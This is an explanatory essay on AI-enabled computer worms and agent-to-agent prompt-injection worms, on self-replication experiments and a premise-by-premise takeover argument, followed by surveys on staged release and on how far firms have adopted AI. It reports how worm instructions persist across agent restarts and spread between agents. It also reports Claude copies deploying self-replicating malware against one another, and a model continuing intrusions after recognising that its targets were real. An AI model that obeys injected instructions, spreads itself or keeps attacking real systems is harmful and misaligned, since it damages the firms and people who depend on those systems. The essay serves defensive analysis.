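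In each of 15 trials, the researchers released the worm into a network of 33 simulated computers, a mix of Linux machines, Windows machines and smart devices, and left it alone for seven days. On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). The paper gives the first share as 73.8%, but that figure seems to exclude machines where the worm never identified the weakness.

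Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take control succeeded, and faulty code written by the model caused most of the failures. But the worm's copies made repeated attempts, and if each independent attempt has a 44% chance, at least one in three would succeed 82% of the time. In two runs the worm reached a seventh generation of copies.

Three machines had security flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. The worm read the published warnings and gained full control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. This is another reason to install security patches quickly.

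The main runs made the worm's spread look faster than it would have been, because every copy used a pool of graphics processors that the researchers provided. They used a pool because they didn't have enough processors for each network. In separate tests, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

### How far the test resembled a real company

Guan and colleagues chose weaknesses from public lists of those that attackers commonly exploit, such as old software and default passwords. The weaknesses were therefore realistic, but the network was unrealistic because every machine had at least one weakness and could reach every other machine, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall.

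The share of machines the worm reaches depends heavily on how many are vulnerable. If only one machine in ten had been vulnerable, the worm would have had about three targets and, at the same success rate, would have taken control of two of them. It would also have spent most of its time on machines it couldn't enter. A large company with a security team probably looks more like this less vulnerable network, while the small firms in a trial town, with old computers and nobody in charge of security, may look more like the one in the experiment.

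A real attacker would have some advantages that the researchers gave up. The researchers did not let the worm hide its activity. They also used a model from 2025, and a worm with a current open-weight model would probably write better code.

In Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns*, David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, called the work a "wake-up call" but said that AI can also help defenders find and repair weaknesses. Lie was not on the team, but he works at the same university as several of its members and gave them feedback on the paper. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a more independent assessment, treats the experiment as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden. It notes that dividing networks, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating machines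 and installing patches would still block the worm's routes.

### A worm that spreads between AI agents

The worm in *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the worry about integration, because it consists of instructions that one AI agent passes to another. The researchers tested it on an isolated copy of OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents that can read messages, change files and use other software. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026.

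The study ran 2,250 trials with five AI models. A trial counted as a success only if the instructions took hold in a new agent, made it carry out a planted command after a restart, and led it to pass them on. This happened in 63% of trials. The rate ranged from 40% for the most resistant model to 84% for the most compliant.

In a separate test, the worm spread over chains of up to five hops. The chains lasted 4.8 hops on average when the agents passed on a fixed file, but only 3.0 when they had to write out the instructions themselves. In the second case, the wording became vaguer and less commanding with each hop. The test appears to have used the most compliant model, so chains of other models might have broken sooner.

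Zhang and colleagues accept that their test simplified real conversations. Agents share many of their channels with people, who might notice an odd request before an agent acts on it. Other messages could also distract the agent from the malicious one.

### Isolation stopped it, but nobody had switched it on

The study tested defences that OpenClaw already had. Its most useful finding is that isolating the agent stopped the worm from spreading, but restricting the commands that the agent may run did not.

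| Setting | Instructions took hold | Agent ran the planted command | Agent passed them on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Isolation | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An infected agent with restricted commands does no visible harm but still infects others, so an operator who checked only for damage would think the problem was solved.

Isolation stopped the worm in all 180 trials. By the rule of three, the worm could still have a success rate of up to 1.7%, but the design gives a better reason for confidence than the trials alone. An isolated agent works on temporary files that the platform discards at the end of each session, so the worm could persist only through a flaw in the isolation itself.

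Written warnings helped much less. Telling agents to be careful with outside messages, and never to change their own settings in response to one, reduced the worm's success rate from 65% to 37% in the four models tested. The warning and the malicious instructions ended up in the same file, and the models often followed whichever was more specific.

Zhang and colleagues then examined OpenClaw settings people had published on the code-sharing site GitHub. None of the 82 files they could read had isolation turned on, and only three restricted commands. In a group of 36 backup files, 29 required a login, but a login only controls who may contact the agent, and the worm arrives through conversations the owner has already allowed.

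These files are not a random sample, and many were templates that may never have run. Only 14 came from active systems. None of those used isolation, which is consistent with up to a fifth of all systems using it. Still, the result suggests that many owners never turn on a defence they already have.

### Can AI models copy themselves?

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on the separate skills they would need to copy themselves, such as obtaining computing power. The researchers concluded that the models posed no credible threat yet but were improving rapidly.

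A year later Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, asked models to break into a test server and install an AI model there. According to Euronews (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of tests and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Both were installing Qwen, an open-weight model, so the tests did not show either of them stealing its own weights. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look far less scary in a company with even moderate monitoring.

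In October, two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman (2026), warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be only months from being able to spread across much cheaper hardware, such as smart ovens and television boxes. In one experiment, they tested worms on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. Of the open-weight models, only GLM-5.2, which is too large to run on such devices, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. The researchers expected small models to match it by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its past rate.

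The model directing the worm ran on a separate server. Because the devices required no login, Anthropic treats the result as an upper bound on real-world success, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Gregory Kurtzer, who founded a version of Linux, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the worm and told it to spread. He wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed", as quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026).

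In another experiment, the researchers divided a small model among 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second. If attacking one machine took 300 answers of 500 tokens each, the boxes would need more than four days to generate them. A worm like this would spread slowly, but few people would notice that their television box was infected, and there would be no central server to switch off.

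### The takeover argument, premise by premise

The fear that malicious code could take over society's systems depends on six premises:

1. Many systems share components.
2. Malicious code can enter one of these components.
3. The code passes from system to system without a human check.
4. It keeps working as it spreads.
5. Defenders cannot isolate systems in time.
6. Control of many systems amounts to control of something society needs.

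The argument needs all six premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given those before it, the chance that all six are true would be about 26%. Nobody has measured these chances, and some premises are much better supported than others.

Hardly anybody disputes that systems share components, and CrowdStrike's outage and the npm worms showed how many systems a single component can reach. The best objection to the takeover argument is Schneier's point that such systems still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates. The worm built by Guan and colleagues weakens this objection because it took over a mix of systems. However, the worm depends on powerful graphics processors, which are scarce. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers that had one, and the others had to send their questions to those five. If defenders isolated every machine running the model,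 the rest of the worm would be unable to plan an attack.

The evidence that malicious code can enter a shared component is just as strong, since attackers have done this to SolarWinds, XZ Utils and LiteLLM. But entering one component is easier than building a worm that spreads around the world by itself. Halstead and Righetti (2026) argue in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that the main obstacle is finding an "elite exploit", an attack that works on widely used software, needs no action by the user and gives the attacker extensive control. NotPetya and WannaCry, the worm that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, both used leaked attacks developed by the American National Security Agency.

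AI may be removing this obstacle. Halstead and Righetti asked a small group of experts and superforecasters (people with strong prediction records) when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. The median answer was 2031 among experts and 2029 among superforecasters. The survey ended before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the report now describes both dates as conservative.

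Both worm experiments support the premise that code can spread without a human check. Although the researchers removed the checks themselves, firms often do the same. Zhang and colleagues found a complaint from an OpenClaw user who had spent 20 to 30 minutes a day approving the agent's actions and then chose a weaker setting. The premise is therefore more likely to hold for a busy small firm than for a bank that requires two people to approve a payment.

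Whether a worm keeps working depends on how it copies itself. Code and fixed files survive repeated copying well, while instructions that agents rewrite tend to become less effective. An AI worm may also change in ways its maker did not intend. The worm built by Guan and colleagues altered its own code several times after failed attacks. Such changes could improve the worm, break it or divert it from its original purpose. Zhou and Freeman found some improvement when small models left notes for later copies. Nolan reports that success at one setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

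The argument assumes that defenders will be too slow, which is doubtful for the worms tested so far. The adaptive worm needed about five days to reach half of an undefended network, and a company that noticed it on the first day could disconnect the infected machines. But many victims would not notice. Two organisations that Anthropic's models broke into by accident in 2026 did not know until Anthropic told them. Faster models will also leave defenders less time. It is reasonable to expect an organisation that monitors its network to isolate infected machines in time, but not to expect the same for millions of household devices.

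The last premise has the least support. Somebody who controls a million television boxes could use them to overload websites, but not to run a waterworks. Wiping a company's computers doesn't give the attacker control of the company either. Even the worst cases that Halstead and Righetti consider plausible for WannaCry and NotPetya involve damage of around $100 billion, which is about ten times what NotPetya caused but only about 0.1% of the world's yearly output.

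The best reply is that a few important systems matter more than millions of ordinary ones. If a water company has let go of the staff who could operate its pumps by hand, whoever controls the software has power over the town. A takeover by malicious code could therefore become more plausible as organisations lose the ability to work without their software, even if worms do not improve.

### Three things that "takeover" can mean

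People use "takeover" to mean widespread disruption, lasting control by an attacker, or AI software that doesn't act on any human's behalf. The evidence for each is very different.

**Widespread disruption** has already happened, and it is the outcome that the worm experiments bear on most directly. They suggest that repairing one flaw may no longer stop a worm. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, the median estimated chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when respondents assumed that AI made elite exploits widely available. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents, so this is a rough guide.

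**Lasting control** is much harder for an attacker to achieve. In the AgentWorm study, the instructions were still present after five restarts in all 90 tests, but nobody was trying to remove them. A worm without a central server is also hard for its maker to steer, as NotPetya's makers found when it hit Russian companies. An attacker who wants to keep giving orders needs a way to send them, which defenders can look for and block.

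AI software acting for no human could mean a worm that keeps running after its maker loses control of it, though it would still be following its maker's original instructions. The experiments make this more plausible, because the adaptive worm can run without its maker or an AI company once it has captured suitable machines.

The phrase could also mean an AI that spreads in pursuit of its own aims. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warned in Futurism that people might soon be unable to shut down a rogue AI because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. The copying experiments provide evidence about models' ability to copy themselves, but little about whether a model would try this without being told to.

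SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic test in which three copies of Claude had to convert the same program into different programming languages and used self-replicating malicious code against one another. In the earlier security tests that reached real organisations, at least one Claude model continued after recognising that its targets were real.

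In both cases the models were pursuing tasks that people had given them. This is worrying evidence about the methods they will use, but not evidence that they want to spread. A model could still cause an outbreak without wanting to spread, if spreading helped it complete an ordinary task.

### Barriers that follow from the evidence

Isolation should be the default, because most people don't change settings. In the town trial, the company could run each firm's assistant in a closed environment and stop it from changing its own standing instructions. Firms could also keep their payment systems on a separate network from their other computers. Guan and colleagues expect even basic network separation to greatly limit their worm's reach. But an isolated assistant can't save its work unless somebody gives it a safe way to do so, and each exception to the isolation needs checking.

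Limited permissions reduce the number of systems that an infected assistant can reach. Suppose 100 agents are infected, each contacts five others a day, and 63% of contacts lead to a new infection. By evening, 415 agents are infected. If operators clean half of them overnight, about 208 remain, so the outbreak roughly doubles each day. If each agent can contact only one other, 163 are infected by evening and about 82 the next morning, so the outbreak shrinks. But if operators clean only 5% a night, the outbreak grows even with this contact limit, so the firms need both measures.

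**Varied components** make it less likely that every firm in the town fails on the same day, but they offer limited protection against a worm. In the AgentWorm study, even the most resistant model would pass the worm to two of every five agents it contacted. Zhang and colleagues also adapted the worm to a rival platform, Hermes Agent, where it succeeded in 57% of trials.

Human approval works only if people have time to read what they approve. If an assistant asks for permission 60 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds, the user will spend half an hour a day on them and soon start clicking "yes" without looking. The company could require approval only for steps that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as paying a new supplier, installing an add-on or changing the assistant's instructions. If that left three requests a day, they would take under two minutes. For a large payment,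 the person should confirm the details by phone, because an infected assistant could write a convincing explanation for the payment.

Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, suggests that people may need to release defensive AI agents onto the internet, like white blood cells. A firm could reasonably let such agents patrol its own network, but releasing them onto other people's machines would be much riskier. In 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm designed to remove another worm and install the missing security patch, but it generated so much traffic that it disrupted many networks.

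**The ability to work without the system** limits the damage when every other barrier fails and gives an attacker less power over the people who depend on the system. The town's firms could keep a recent copy of their records offline and a phone number for each supplier. They could also switch the assistant off for one day a month to see what stops working. This will cost them some money, but if they can't manage one planned day without the assistant, they are unlikely to manage a week without it after an attack.

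## Surveys: what experts advise and how closely firms check the AI they install

Researchers need surveys to find out how many firms have put in place the barriers that stop a worm in laboratory experiments. Surveys can also collect specialists' advice. The answers are opinions and reports of what people do, so even unanimous support for staged release would not be evidence that it prevents harm.

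### How experts rate staged release

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 specialists, out of 303 invited, on ways to reduce the risks of the largest AI models. The respondents, who worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons of mass destruction or discrimination, rated how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. One of the measures was deploying powerful models in stages.

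| Risk | Agreed that staged release would reduce it | Rank among 27 measures | Agreement on the top measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical sectors | 59% | 21st | 91% |
| Harm to democratic processes | 51% | Joint 13th | 72% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 62% | 22nd | 91% |
| Bias and discrimination | 58% | Joint 14th | 80% |

A majority of the experts expected staged release to help with every risk, but it never ranked near the top. It ranked 21st for critical sectors, a category that includes cyberattacks on infrastructure and is the closest match to the risk of integrating algorithms without checks. The top measure in that category was reporting safety incidents and sharing security information. At least 91% of the experts thought each measure was technically feasible, so doubts about feasibility do not explain staged release's modest rating.

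The ratings alone do not show the experts' reasons. They may have been thinking of harms that depend on how widely a technology is used, attackers who wait for wide release, models with public weights, or the false confidence that a trial can give when it finds no problems.

They raised similar doubts about the more popular measures. Some thought that outside audits might not be enough for complex or long-term risks, and several warned that a company assessing its own model has an interest in releasing it. Others pointed out that nobody can predict every risk before release, which is an argument for staged release, since a trial can reveal problems that nobody predicted.

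The ratings may also be too high. Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out properly, and that a capable regulator oversaw them. No law required the limited releases of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 in 2026, and they had no published stopping rule, so the same experts might have rated them lower.

The sample was small and leaned towards people who worry about AI. Only 8% of respondents worked in industry, and three of the six researchers belonged to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Even in a random sample of 76 people, a result of 59% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the exact ranks mean little. But the gap between 59% and 91% is too wide to come from sampling error alone.

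### Why an earlier survey found more support

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, found much higher support. They asked 92 experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks) should do. Of the 51 who replied, 47 (92%) agreed that these companies should deploy models in stages.

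The two results are compatible because the questions were different. Someone can think it sensible for a company to release its models in stages and still doubt that this would do much to prevent a cyberattack. The experts in the 2023 survey also supported nearly all of the 50 practices listed. Average support was 85%, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording made it easy to agree.

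Only 49% of respondents strongly agreed with staged deployment, compared with 92% for assessing a model's risks before release. Staged deployment ranked about 32nd of the 50 practices by average strength of agreement. Schuett and colleagues suggest that the statement was too general, since the right way to release a model depends on the circumstances.

Respondents were more divided about updates. About 80% thought that companies should treat an updated model similarly to a new one, but 14% disagreed, one of the highest levels of disagreement in the survey. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users supports the majority's view. The minority may have been thinking of the burden of repeating a long trial after every small fix.

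Only 56% agreed that companies should notify affected parties before deploying a powerful model, and another 22% did not know. A town trial could not work without such notice, because residents can't report problems with an experiment they don't know about.

About half of the respondents worked at AI companies, and on average they supported the listed practices more strongly than academics or people from civil society did. This is mildly encouraging, but agreeing with a practice in an anonymous survey doesn't commit a company to following it.

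### Who should decide when to stop

Uuk and colleagues identified eight priority measures, based on the ratings and on which combinations of ten measures the experts would choose. Staged release was not among them, but one of the eight was a set of red lines, drawn by a third party, that would trigger an immediate halt to a model's development or release. Recent staged releases lacked such red lines. Between 51% and 78% of the experts thought this measure would be effective, depending on the risk.

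The later *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) collected the views of 166 experts between August and October 2024. They generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set these thresholds alone. They also wanted separate thresholds for separate decisions, such as when a system needs more scrutiny, when it needs more safeguards, and when its developer should pause.

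The town trial could use the same approach. For example, one misdirected payment could trigger an investigation, and three in a month could stop the assistant from paying invoices. If the company, the town and a regulator agreed on these numbers beforehand, the company would find it harder to explain away a bad result.

In June 2026 the University of Queensland (2026) published experts' estimates for 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts thought that if nobody acted to reduce these risks over the next five years, 18 of them would each have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, defined as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. With pragmatic mitigations, the number fell to five. The experts therefore expect precautions to help a great deal, but their estimates cover mitigations in general, so we can infer little from them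 about how much staged release would contribute.

The definition of catastrophe is also broad. A worm as damaging as the worst plausible version of NotPetya could cost about $100 billion, which would be terrible but far less so than the deaths of a million people.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also reports that experts in the survey held developers and governing bodies mainly responsible for addressing the risks, and considered users and the public most vulnerable. The company in the town trial has the same conflict of interest, which is a good reason for the observers to work for someone else.

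### How far firms have integrated AI

In early May 2026, 19.8% of American firms reported using AI in some part of their business during the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. By sector, it was about 40% in information, 34% in finance and insurance, and 14% in retail. The overall share for the second quarter was just over 21%, according to TechInformed, which cites a government working paper.

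*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Those firms employed 32% of workers, because large firms adopt AI more often. About 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing, business strategy, or IT.

Some firms may not know how much AI they use. The working paper found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. In at least 5% of firms, therefore, workers used AI although the firm reported no use in a business function. The true share must be higher, because some of the 18% had no workers using AI for their tasks.

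Surveys of individuals suggest the same. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025. Even if every worker in the firms that reported using AI had used it, that would account for only 32%. The surveys cover somewhat different groups of people, so the nine-point gap is rough, but it matters because a firm cannot check AI that it does not know its staff are using.

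### Does anybody check it?

A firm can use AI and still have a person check its output, as when a salesperson asks a chatbot to improve a letter and reads the result before sending it.

In the Census Bureau's working paper, 66% of the firms that used AI used it only to help with tasks, not to take them over. The other third make up about 6% of all American firms. Unchecked integration is probably most common among them, but it can also happen at other firms, so the total could exceed 6%. An employee might forward a chatbot's answer without reading it, or a firm might not know that software it bought now includes an AI agent.

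The Bureau's figures therefore show that integration is still limited, but not whether it is unchecked. It could learn more by adding a few questions to its AI survey, which already covers staff training and changes to how people work:

- Does the firm keep a list of its AI agents, including those inside software it bought?
- Which of them can spend money, change records or install software?
- Which of those actions need a person's approval?
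- When did somebody last switch each agent off, and what stopped working?

The last question is better than asking whether the firm could switch off its agents, because most managers would say yes without having tried. Even Cloudflare, which has far better engineers than most firms, caused an outage in December 2025 by using an off switch.

Inspecting real systems, as Zhang and colleagues did with published OpenClaw settings, would be more reliable than asking managers about them. A national survey could do both by inspecting the systems at a few hundred of the firms it questions. Polls by companies that sell AI security tools are a poor substitute because those companies profit from alarming answers.

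### The argument that adoption is already slow

If firms adopt AI slowly and cautiously, society may already be getting something like a staged test without organising one. Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known version of this argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning those methods into products, and from the even slower process by which people and organisations change how they work. A hospital cannot reorganise itself as quickly as a better model can appear. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up clearly in productivity statistics because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

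They argue that safety slows adoption further in consequential tasks. They had earlier examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. Complex models are harder to test for every situation, and regulators often demand such tests. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, partly because each round of learning on real roads could be only slightly larger than the last.

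They also warn against confusing the number of users with the amount of use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The 2026 data support part of this argument. Almost four-fifths of firms still did not report using AI, and most firms that reported using it did so in a few functions where mistakes are rarely fatal. Among firms with fewer than 20 employees, AI use did not change significantly between December and May. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment.

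Adoption is no longer very slow. Allen reports that the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. The figures jumped at the end of 2025, partly because the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function. Since that change, the share has risen from about 18% around the turn of the year to just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026. If it keeps rising by three points every five months, half of American firms will use AI by about 2030. This projection is crude, and using a chatbot once a fortnight is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory. Even so, adoption would be fast compared with that of electricity.

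The national average also understates adoption among the firms that matter most for integration. At the turn of the year, 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance already used AI. In the earlier example of a worm, an outbreak could grow once more than 20% of systems ran the same algorithm. Large banks use various AI products, so they may be well below that threshold. But slow adoption among small shops will not protect the banks if most of those products rely on the same model.

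Slow adoption also doesn't guarantee careful adoption. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples is a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who has not yet noticed the infection. Hospitals used the tool on patients despite the general caution about AI in medicine. A trial in a few hospitals that compared its predictions with what happened would probably have exposed the fault.

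Gradual adoption gives regulators time to arrange such trials, and firms' plans provide some warning. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and use at the end of June matched this, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Firms were less accurate in 2023, when they expected adoption to grow by over a quarter in six months but it grew by 14%. A regulator could use these plans to see in which sectors firms expect to adopt AI soon, and start the trials there.

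### What the public thinks

In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too quickly in their country, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. The poll of 2,140 adults was conducted in late September and has a margin of error of 2.9 points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought the pace was too fast.

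About eight in ten respondents wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, but 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

These answers suggest that many people would welcome a slower release, but AP-NORC's summary includes no question about testing AI before release. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want small trials, a pause in development or a ban. They might also support trials in general but object to one in their own town. A more useful poll would describe a specific trial, including who could stop it and who would pay for any damage, and ask whether people would accept it where they live.
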